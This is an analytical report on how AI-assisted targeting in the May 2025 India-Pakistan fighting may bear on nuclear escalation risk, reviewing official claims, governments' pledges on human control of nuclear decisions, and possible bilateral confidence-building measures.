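The Indian Army used AI during four days of fighting with Pakistan in May 2025 and has since publicly described how. There is no public evidence that AI played any part in either country's nuclear command during the fighting. But Sahar Khan (2026) argues in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that AI in conventional forces can affect nuclear decisions even when it is not part of nuclear command. In this argument, software finds targets faster, so forces strike more of them each hour. The other side then has less time to check what is happening, misreads a conventional attack as something worse, and starts signalling with its nuclear weapons.

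### The four days

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist spot near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a false-flag operation. The next day India suspended a treaty on sharing river water. Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war. The fighting began two weeks later. The table draws mainly on the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary. It also uses figures from the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* and from the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026).

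| Date | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May, after midnight | Strikes nine sites it links to militant groups | Shoots down several Indian aircraft |
| Night of 7 May and morning of 8 May | Attacks air-defence radars, including one in Lahore | Sends drones to 15 places in India, but denies it |
| Night of 8 May | Sends armed drones against four air-defence sites | Sends more drones and missiles, to 36 places by India's count |
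| Night of 9 May and morning of 10 May | Fires missiles at nine air bases and three air-defence units | Fires Fatah-I and Fatah-II missiles at Indian bases |
| 10 May, 5 p.m. Indian time | Ceasefire | Ceasefire |

India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time in a conflict, and Pakistan fired its first conventional ballistic missiles at India. Fewer than 200 people died, many of them from shelling in Kashmir. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the fighting the worst direct violence between the two countries since 1999.

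Many details are still disputed. Pakistan claims to have shot down six Indian jets on the first day, and Clary found evidence for up to four. According to The Statesman's *Operation Sindoor*, Indian officers claimed a year later to have struck 11 airfields and destroyed 13 aircraft. The two governments also disagree about who began the heaviest exchange. Sood describes India's strikes on the air bases as retaliation, while Pakistan's foreign minister said the strike on one of those bases had forced Pakistan to retaliate.

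### What the armed forces say they used AI for

Most of the evidence on AI in the fighting comes from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems directorate during the conflict and briefed journalists on 6 October 2025. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), the army combined about 23 applications into a common picture of operations, intelligence and supplies. AI merged data from many sensors, and small language models helped analyse it. Officers used AI to assess threats and to review the previous three hours of fighting. Heat maps helped them decide where to send resources, and a weather program helped them aim long-range artillery.

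Developers trained another program, which collated electronic intelligence, on about 26 years of data on Pakistani sensors, including their frequencies, their movements and the units that used them. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* reports that the army also put live feeds from drones, radars and satellites on a single screen for the commander. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* quotes Sahni as saying the modelling and live data showed where a gun or missile unit would be on the border, with 94 per cent accuracy. Sahni also said that AI had shortened the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it, and that humans had stayed in the loop.

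These are official statements, but Sahni was describing tools that his former directorate had helped to build. The published accounts do not give the time saved or define the 94 per cent figure. It could be the share of signals that the software matched to the right unit, or the share of predicted positions where a unit turned up. Neither would measure how many units the software missed. If each predicted position had a 94 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be a 54 per cent chance that ten were all right and a 5 per cent chance that 50 were.

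This software probably contributed little to India's best-known strikes. Outsiders had linked the compounds at Muridke and Bahawalpur to militant groups for decades, and air bases have fixed locations. AI could have been more useful to the artillery in Kashmir, by helping to find guns that had changed position.

Some commentators make much stronger claims than Sahni did. A January 2026 article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center, states that AI targeting was behind direct strikes on major cities and bases, but does not identify any. Saima Afzal writes in *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia* (2026) that rapid detection of activity set off faster alerts in at least one phase of the crisis. Afzal gives no date, place or unit, and the passage of Clary's study linked in Afzal's article is about precise strikes and air defence.

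Pakistan has published no comparable account of its use of AI. Its air force attributed its success on 7 May to a better picture of the radar and radio environment. Some outside observers suspect that the air force had connected its fighters more closely to sensors on the ground and in the air. Such a network could include AI, but there is no public proof that it did.

### Plans and exercises since the conflict

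*Army plans rollout of AI by 2026-27* (Dutta, 2025) reported in July 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the Indian Army had drawn up a roadmap for using AI in drone swarms, battlefield monitoring, combat simulations, information warfare and decision support. One early priority was software that uses language models to condense long reports. Sahni said in October that the army's own large language model would be working within six months. Software that summarises reports for a corps headquarters could do the same for the national security adviser, so these tools could reach nuclear decision-makers without anyone deciding to put AI into nuclear command.

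Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, India's chief of the Integrated Defence Staff, said in June 2025 that the side that observes, decides and acts fastest would win future wars. But the Indian analyst Manoj Joshi considers India clearly behind the United States and China in AI, and is concerned about the quality of the AI its military can get.

The Pakistan Air Force's AI centre works on automatic threat recognition, data fusion and electronic warfare. Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the Indian opposition, has suggested that Pakistan's and China's forces were integrated during the conflict. The January article in South Asian Voices finds some research exchanges at the centre but no sign of shared operational systems or live data links.

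In February 2026 Pakistan's air force held an exercise called Golden Eagle, which it said focused on "AI-enabled, net-centric operations". Crewed aircraft worked with attack drones under heavy jamming, and a command centre at Air Headquarters in Islamabad directed the exercise. Radio Pakistan's *PAF conducts Exercise Golden Eagle in Southern Command* (2026) and the Associated Press of Pakistan's *PAF conducts Exercise Golden Eagle in Southern Air Command's area* carry nearly identical text from the military's press office, so they count as one source. The text does not explain what the AI did. Later that month the air chief announced a home-grown "kill chain" across several domains, according to ARY News' *PAF establishes unique home-grown multi-domain 'Kill Chain'* (2026). These reports are good evidence that the air force wants to fight faster, but they give little indication of how fast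 it can fight now.

### Where the fighting came close to nuclear command

#### The strikes

Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi is just over a mile from the military body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. An official who visited the base after India's attack said it had destroyed two roofs and hit the hangar of a refuelling aircraft. A senior Indian officer said it had hit an operations command centre. India had a conventional reason to attack either the hangar or the command centre, but Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India intended.

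India's attacks on air-defence radars have received less attention but may matter as much, because Pakistan would rely on those radars for most of any missile warning it got. Clary notes that each successful attack made it easier for Indian aircraft to punish Pakistan later. India presented the attacks as a measured reply to Pakistani drones, but to Pakistan they could have looked like preparation for something much larger.

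Rumours also spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti denied this on 12 May, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation.

#### The meeting that Pakistan denied

On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Later that day the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said no meeting had taken place. BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* describes the announcement as a calculated reminder of Pakistan's nuclear capability, but adds that outsiders may never know whether it was symbolic or a genuine alert. Even without a meeting, the announcement may have served its purpose by signalling to Washington and Delhi that Pakistan was thinking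 about its nuclear weapons.

American officials were already worried by then. At about 9.30 p.m. Indian time on 9 May, Vice President JD Vance called Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. Sood links the change in the American assessment partly to reports that Pakistan was scheduling the meeting. Clary points out that Pakistan's public statements about it came only the next morning, so they can't have caused the call. American officials may have seen Pakistan preparing short-range missiles, or some change in the readiness of its nuclear weapons, but no public evidence supports either explanation.

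#### The calls that ended the fighting

India says it used the military hotline on 7 May to tell Pakistan that it had hit only militant sites and did not want to escalate. On 10 May the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and then to both foreign ministers. The two armies' directors-general of military operations agreed the ceasefire by telephone that afternoon. Pakistan thanked President Donald Trump for his help, while India insisted that the two countries had settled it between themselves.

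### How each side explains the escalation

Sood gives an Indian explanation based on terrorism and domestic politics. The Modi government had retaliated with force after the attacks of 2016 and 2019, more heavily the second time, and Indians expected it to go further in 2025. Sood argues that neither side made nuclear threats, apart from the episode of the meeting, and that leaders in both countries have contained past crises fairly well.

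Pakistan's government rejects the idea that India has found a way to fight a conventional war without risking a nuclear one, and says its counterstrikes disproved it. Umer Farooq, an analyst in Islamabad quoted by the BBC, thinks deterrence still holds because Pakistan answered conventional strikes with conventional strikes.

The best outside evidence on perceptions is McClafferty's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026), which is based on interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former diplomats and officers. McClafferty finds that most of the escalation was deliberate, meaning that each side knowingly crossed a threshold to gain an advantage. Both sides believed they could control the fighting and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, though Indians and Pakistanis differed on how much reason there was. This confidence encouraged them to take greater risks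 in conventional fighting.

The interviewees did not make the decisions themselves, and they spoke after the crisis had ended safely, which makes it easier to remember events as having been under control. McClafferty also finds risks of accidental escalation and of inadvertent escalation, in which one side does something without realising that the other will see it as crossing a line. If Sahar Khan is right, AI would cause inadvertent escalation.

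### Testing the argument against May 2025

The conflict gives some support to the first step, faster targeting. Sahni said AI had shortened the army's kill chain, which is plausible for software that puts many sensor feeds on one screen. But there are no figures to support the claim, and it covers only the army. The air force was responsible for the strikes on the air bases.

It is much more doubtful that AI led to more strikes per hour. If India attacked nine sites on the first day, 11 on 8 May (a Pakistani count), four that night and 12 on 10 May, it struck about 36 targets beyond the border fighting in 87 hours, or one every 2.4 hours. In the 2026 war against Iran, the United States hit 2,000 targets in four days, or about 21 an hour, according to an April 2026 article in South Asian Voices. India could strike in short bursts, since its government says the first mission took only 23 minutes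 (Press Information Bureau), but it then paused for more than a day. Political choices held back the rate of strikes. Clary thinks India may even have lost aircraft on 7 May because it left Pakistan's air defences alone to show restraint. India's May 2025 strikes beyond the border fighting contradict the second step. That step cannot be tested for artillery in Kashmir, where the army's AI was probably most useful, because neither side has published the number of targets.

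The fighting in May 2025 supports the claim that time to verify can run out, but not the claim that AI was the reason. By one Pakistani adviser's account, the military had less than a minute to judge an incoming missile at Nur Khan. The time was short because the missile flew fast and low. Using AI to find targets sooner doesn't change how long the defender has after the launch. It is more likely to reduce the time the attacker has to check each target. If an officer needs half an hour to verify a target, 36 targets take 18 hours of work, which a small staff can easily manage over four days. At the American rate of 500 targets a day, the same checks would take 250 hours of work every day.

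The fourth step, a mistaken reading of intent, has the best support, though people seem to have caused the mistakes. No public report describes software misidentifying a target in these four days. Pakistan denied sending drones on the night of 7 May, so the Pakistani public saw India's retaliation the next morning as a fresh attack. India described its response as equal in kind and intensity. Even Pakistanis who believed it was retaliation may have found strikes on Karachi and Lahore out of proportion to drones over smaller Indian cities.

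AI could be a new source of such mistakes. The April article in South Asian Voices warns that rocket, artillery and missile units can have similar signatures, and that software relying on old records could pick an outdated target. It cites an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly relied on outdated data and killed nearly 170 civilians. In South Asia, the equivalent error might be striking a missile unit that old records still listed as conventional after it had received a nuclear role.

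The evidence for the last step, nuclear signalling, consists of one announcement and one denial. Clary finds that there was less open nuclear signalling in May 2025 than in many earlier crises between India and Pakistan, although the fighting was heavier. If faster conventional war reliably led to nuclear signals, there should have been more of them. The main reason for caution is that the unexplained American intelligence of 9 May might have concerned a nuclear alert that Pakistan never announced.

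### Whether the crisis needed AI at all

Politics, missiles and geography can explain the escalation of May 2025 without any role for AI. India had been retaliating on a growing scale since 2016, and it now had more long-range weapons to use. Several of Pakistan's most important headquarters are close to an air base that India had ordinary military reasons to attack.

The 2019 crisis strengthens this explanation, because it involved both a nuclear signal and a misreading six years before the Indian Army announced any use of AI in combat. After one Indian air raid and one Pakistani reply, a Pakistani military spokesman pointedly mentioned a meeting of the command authority. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wrote that Indian officials believed Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack, while Pakistan's army chief told another American official that India had moved its nuclear weapons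 first. Pompeo says it took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Indian officials have accused him of exaggerating.

The objection is right about May 2025, or at least nothing public contradicts it. It is less convincing about the next crisis, because AI could make the same missiles and the same politics more dangerous. The heaviest strikes of the conflict came in the nineteen and a half hours between Vance's call to Modi and the ceasefire. At the American rate in Iran, about 400 strikes would fit into that time. India probably does not have enough missiles to keep up that rate for long, but even a much lower rate would leave diplomats further behind. McClafferty's finding that both sides felt in control also depends on leaders having time to read each other's signals.

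AI could also make a crisis calmer. In May 2025, India's air defences stopped most of the Pakistani drones and missiles, so the attacks did little visible damage and gave India less reason to hit back harder. South Asian Voices reports an Indian claim that Akashteer, an AI-powered network, helped stop them. If so, automation may have reduced the pressure to escalate. Clary also told the BBC that the danger of nuclear use stays fairly small without major ground combat, and better targeting from a distance might make a ground invasion less attractive to India.

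The greater worry is how Pakistan may react to Sahni's public claim that India could predict where its missile units would be. Pakistan can use decoys and move the units more often. In August 2025 it also announced a separate Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles, which could make them easier to distinguish from nuclear ones if India can tell the units apart. But the short-range Nasr would still have to operate near the border, where India claims its predictions work best. Even if Pakistani commanders doubt the 94 per cent figure, they may send Nasr batteries out of their garrisons earlier in the next crisis, before the first strike.

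## What governments have promised about human control

China, India and Pakistan have all said, in different words, that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. None of these statements is legally binding or provides for inspections. They also would not prevent Pakistan from dispersing its Nasr batteries early, because human commanders could order this out of fear of India's targeting software.

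### China's statement with the United States

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI traces the statement to talks on AI the two governments held in May. China had called for human control of weapons before, but had not specified that it meant nuclear ones.

The two presidents did not define human control or agree on how to check it. Scharre and Depp (2026), who had earlier argued for such a commitment, call this one a valuable first step but say much work remains.

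The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than what Western nuclear states have promised on their own. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. France and Britain have a similar policy, which the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes. These promises also cover at least some of the work before and after the decision. Under the Lima statement, software could assess a warning and offer Xi a single option, and China would still comply as long as Xi approved that option himself.

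China used more general language in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. It wrote that humans should bear ultimate responsibility for military AI and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control. It had used a similar phrase in a 2021 position paper, where it also wrote that humans should be able to suspend such weapons at any time. SIPRI sees the return to this wording as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change.

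The white paper does not retract the Lima statement and could be read as covering conventional missiles too. But China has not said which weapons are "relevant", and a warning satellite or a program that ranks options may not count as a weapon. After Donald Trump replaced Biden, China may also have seen little reason to repeat a promise it had made with Biden.

### The US–China talks of 2026

After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The accounts of that meeting differ:

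- Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.
- China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke reports both versions in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).
- Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

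Bessent's version would go much further than the Lima statement because it would also cover conventional war. Taken literally, it might rule out the automatic guns that both navies use to shoot down incoming missiles. But an officer who switches on such a gun is also "involved" in a sense, so the promise could mean almost nothing. China's phrase is about AI in general and does not mention nuclear weapons. The Lima statement therefore remains the most specific written promise on nuclear weapons and AI that China has made with the United States.

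The incident channel could be more useful than another declaration. For example, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network by accident, Washington could explain the mistake before Chinese officers concluded that an attack had begun. The channel would work only if both governments agreed on what counted as an incident and answered each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Probably only the two governments could see whether the channel was being used.

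### The 2025 UN resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which Mexico had proposed, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI in these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

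The resolution is legally a recommendation, even where the Assembly uses the word "demands". In UN usage, "nuclear-weapon states" usually means the five countries the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as such, which include China but not India or Pakistan. India and Pakistan could therefore argue that the request to publish policies does not apply to them.

The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. China, India and Pakistan abstained, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that the same six had opposed the draft in committee, along with Argentina and Burundi. Voting against the resolution did not necessarily mean opposing human control, since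 the text takes note of American, British and French commitments to such control.

#### Why the three abstained

India (2025) explained its abstention to the committee. It said that humans would make decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that AI in NC3 raised questions but could also improve these systems. It added that states had no common understanding of some of the concepts, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

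India's explanation is consistent with its abstention, because its promise covers only the decision, while the resolution covers the entire system, including the warning and communications where India thinks AI might help. India's complaint about undefined concepts also has wider support. Switzerland voted for the draft but wanted it to take more account of what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between the risks of AI and its opportunities.

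China's reasons probably had more to do with secrecy. In the same round of voting, it objected to a Japanese resolution partly because some countries were trying to turn nuclear transparency into a uniform standard, as UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records. China insisted that transparency measures be voluntary and suited to each state's circumstances. A request to publish doctrine on AI in nuclear command would raise a similar problem, even though the Assembly made reporting to other forums voluntary.

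Pakistan's abstention is more surprising, because in views submitted to the UN on military AI it supported human control over nuclear use and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. But its main worries are attacks on nuclear command and the use of AI to find nuclear forces, and the resolution does not restrict either. Pakistan also wants the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to negotiate on the subject. The conference works by consensus, which gives Pakistan a veto. It has used that veto for years to block talks on a treaty to stop producing nuclear material for weapons.

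Russia raised an objection similar to India's, but voted no. It said that states had not agreed on what AI or human control meant, and that those with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any discussion. Egypt, which voted in favour, complained that the nuclear states did not support the text even after Mexico weakened it to win them over.

#### Other votes, and statements since

The Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan were not among the ten states that opposed it or abstained, according to the United Nations. The United States voted against it, though it had supported a similar text a year earlier. Bjertén and Varella report that American diplomats objected to any step towards a global governance regime for AI. The Trump administration has since pursued talks with China instead, without India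 or Pakistan.

The Assembly put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of its 2026 session. Ballawar's *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (2026) compares the resolution with a 2026 Indian statement to the Conference on Disarmament and finds that both treat human judgement as central to nuclear decisions. India seems to have kept its position on the launch decision without accepting the resolution's wider scope. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

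### Summits and talks on autonomous weapons

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023, produce voluntary principles. The only REAIM text that dealt directly with nuclear weapons was the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in Seoul, which emphasised human control over their use. According to SIPRI, 63 countries endorsed it, but China and India did not.

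SIPRI says China also stayed out of the 2023 Call to Action, but Reuters reported at the time that China was among the signatories. If Reuters was right, China accepted a general text and then refused a more specific one that mentioned nuclear weapons. Two months after that refusal, China made a similar promise with Biden, so it may have objected to a Western-led forum more than to the principle. Pakistan sees some value in initiatives outside the UN, but argues that they lack universal participation and could fragment the rules.

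The three countries also disagree about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. States discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

| Country | Position on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|
| China | Ban the "unacceptable" ones by treaty and reduce the risks of the rest |
| India | Human judgement and oversight are essential, but existing law and non-binding rules are enough |
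| Pakistan | A binding protocol against weapons that lack human control or cannot comply with the laws of war |

China's position is less strict than it looks, because in 2022 it defined unacceptable weapons narrowly. To meet the definition, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once it has started. India and Pakistan's disagreement fits their interests. India has more money for advanced weapons and wants to keep its options open, while Pakistan would benefit from a treaty that restrained India.

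Even the protocol Pakistan wants would not address most of the nuclear problem. It would apply to a drone that selects its own targets, but probably not to software used to warn a prime minister that an attack is likely.

### What a promise about the launch decision leaves open

Su and colleagues point out that states broadly agree on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, but have not defined which actions that control covers. The table compares the main wordings, interpreted as literally as possible.

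| Activity | China–US statement, 2024 | American, British and French promises | UN resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and assessing an attack | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision | Covered |
| Drawing up options | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision | Covered |
| Deciding on nuclear use | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sending the order | Unclear | Covered if critical to carrying it out | Covered |
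| Choosing conventional targets | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

India's and Pakistan's own statements are about decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their scope is close to that of the China–US statement.

Governments can also interpret "control" loosely. Software with a human *in* the loop waits for someone to approve its action, while software with a human *on* the loop goes ahead unless someone stops it. A government might believe it had kept human control and oversight if a warning system automatically told missile crews to prepare for launch while an officer watched and could cancel the alert. But if the alert took ten seconds to reach the crews and the officer needed a minute to assess it, the crews would start preparing before the officer could decide whether to cancel it.

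None of the promises specifies which human must decide. Pakistan could give a battery commander advance permission to fire a Nasr missile without breaking such a promise, because a human would still make the decision. The Soviet Perimeter system would arguably have complied too, since it left the final choice to duty officers in a bunker. The promises therefore mainly rule out full automation, which no government in Asia is known to want.

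Nothing in the table restricts the use of AI in conventional attacks, even attacks on nuclear forces. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He says India launched such an attack in 2025, but there is no public proof that AI chose the target.

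### Changes a government could make alone

Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states start with easy, near-term goals. A government could make some of the most useful changes without an agreement with a rival, but the rival could not check whether it had made them.

#### Separate sensor verdicts

Assessing satellite and radar data separately would guard against faults in the software that combines them. This safeguard would matter mainly in China, since India and Pakistan have too little time to launch on warning. Planners who fear missing an attack might object that officers would lose time when the two assessments disagreed.

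The United States cannot use satellites to check the layout of a Chinese warning display. China could describe its procedure or demonstrate it to visitors, but it could change the procedure the next day. The main reason to adopt this design is to protect China from its own mistakes, so the lack of outside checks matters less than it would for a limit on missiles.

#### Testing standards

Su and colleagues also propose principles on accountability, safety and reliability testing, backed by technical standards and oversight. Testing might expose faults such as inconsistent advice, but it could not prove that a system would work in a real nuclear attack.

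Russia and India would probably object that states have not agreed on the basic terms, and the Trump administration opposes anything that resembles global regulation. Secrecy is another obstacle, because test results would show an enemy how to fool the system. Governments could publish their test methods and keep the results secret. Rivals could then judge whether the tests were demanding, but not whether a particular system had passed.

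#### Pauses and firebreaks

Sahar Khan proposes that Indian and Pakistani air defences adopt "pause-and-verify" rules. When an alert was ambiguous, crews would need a second confirmation before widening the set of targets they could attack. This could stop a spoofed radar track from leading to attacks on launchers across the border.

Air-defence officers would reasonably object to any rule that delayed firing at an incoming missile, since they might have only half a minute. A pause makes more sense for retaliation, which can usually wait. The other side could not see the rule, but it might notice that retaliation no longer followed within minutes.

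Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in advanced command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For instance, targeting software could keep a known nuclear storage site off a strike list unless a senior commander overrode it. Commanders might object that an enemy could protect conventional missiles by parking them beside such a site. The software would also protect only the sites its designers knew about, and states hide many of the most dangerous ones.

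### Using the agreements between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan already have several arrangements that could cover incidents involving AI, although they negotiated all of them before AI became a concern.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Military hotline, 1971 | Calls between the directors-general of military operations | Neither side has to use it for every incident |
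| Agreement on nuclear facilities, 1988 | No attacks on them, and an exchange of lists every 1 January | Leaves out command posts and missile bases |
| Airspace agreement, 1991 | Combat aircraft stay 10 kilometres from the other side's airspace | Written with crewed aircraft in mind |
| Lahore memorandum, 1999 | Notice of accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents that could risk nuclear war | Leaves each side to judge the risk |
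| Agreement on missile tests, 2005 | At least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | Leaves out cruise missiles |
| Agreement on nuclear accidents, 2007 | Immediate notice of accidents with nuclear weapons that could cause fallout or war | Leaves out conventional weapons |

Some agreements between India and Pakistan have survived very bad relations. In April 2025 Pakistan said it might suspend all its agreements with India, and two weeks later the countries were at war. They still exchanged their lists of nuclear facilities on 1 January 2026, as they had every year since 1992. The agreement on nuclear accidents runs for five years at a time. The two governments renewed it in 2012 and 2017, but its status since 2022 is less clear.

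#### Notice of accidents

A new promise to report "AI-related accidents" would be hard to apply. In the first minutes after an unplanned launch, it may be unclear whether software, a loose connector or a crew member caused it. Armed forces would also be reluctant to admit that their software had failed.

A better rule would require a country to call the hotline at once if one of its missiles or armed drones crosses the border without orders, whatever the cause. This would have applied to the BrahMos accident in 2022. The Lahore memorandum already covers "unexplained" incidents, so India and Pakistan could clarify that promise instead of negotiating a new one.

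The call might come too late to prevent damage, but it could still prevent retaliation. Unlike most of the other proposals, this one would let each side see whether the other had complied, because the country whose radar tracked the missile would know whether anyone had called. However, an attacker could also call and claim that a deliberate strike was an accident, which would be believable if it had fired one missile but not if it had fired 20.

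#### Notice of tests

The 2005 agreement prevents a planned ballistic missile test from looking like an attack. It also keeps test sites at least 40 kilometres from the border and planned impact areas at least 75 kilometres away. Pakistan has sought for years to extend the agreement to cruise missiles, which both countries now fire in war, but India has not agreed.

Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because governments usually warn airlines and ships before a test, and the other side may detect the launch. Advance notice would also help any software that classifies missile launches, since engineers could label the data correctly. But it would not cover drone swarm exercises unless the two countries added them.

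#### A line for drone incidents

Khan also recommends a dedicated channel for the two countries to quickly establish who sent a drone and why. This could prevent one side from blaming the other's government for a drone that smugglers or militants had launched. Existing hotlines depend on people having time to work this out. On the night of 8 May 2025, India counted 300 to 400 Pakistani drones. At two minutes per drone, officers would need ten hours to discuss 300 of them, so they would have to exchange information about groups of drones instead.

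The main objection is political, because a government that wants to deny an attack will not confirm it on a hotline. Pakistan, for example, denied sending drones the night before. The channel is more likely to work in peacetime, when both sides might want to explain a stray drone. Each side would know whether the other had answered but could not tell whether the answer was true.

#### Attacks on nuclear facilities and command networks

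India and Pakistan could add command posts to the 1988 agreement, in line with Hayes's proposal to protect high commands. This would make it less likely that either side mistook a conventional attack for an attempt to disarm it. Both armies would probably object, because they would have to reveal where the posts were, and each might suspect the other of listing ordinary headquarters. It would be easy to see an attack on a listed post, but hard to tell whether a list was false or incomplete.

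A less ambitious step would be to load the existing lists into targeting software, so that a program could not recommend a listed facility as a target by mistake. Either country could do this without the other's permission. The lists give the latitude and longitude of each facility, but they would not give the software the locations of most missile sites.

Khan recommends an informal understanding not to carry out cyber operations against networks close to nuclear command. Pakistan has proposed a stricter rule at the UN, which would ban using AI to manipulate data or target NC3. Either measure could make leaders less likely to mistake a communications failure for an attack. Intelligence agencies that want to spy on these networks would object, and a victim might be unable to prove who carried out an intrusion or whether they used AI.

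#### A joint declaration

Khan proposes that India and Pakistan jointly declare that neither will delegate nuclear launch authority to a machine. Both already support human decisions on nuclear use, so the declaration would not require them to change their stated policies and would prevent very little. It might ease a future fear that one side had automated its retaliation, but the other side could not inspect the command system to check.

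A joint statement on human control would be difficult because India has refused to resume a broad dialogue until Pakistan acts against militant groups, and Pakistan regards this refusal as an excuse to avoid talking about Kashmir. Two separate statements with the same wording would achieve nearly as much. They would be more useful if they also covered advance permission for officers to use nuclear weapons, but Pakistan would be reluctant to discuss this because uncertainty about the Nasr missile is part of its deterrent.

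China and India have no comparable agreements with each other on missile tests or nuclear accidents. China has resisted formal nuclear talks with India because it does not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state.
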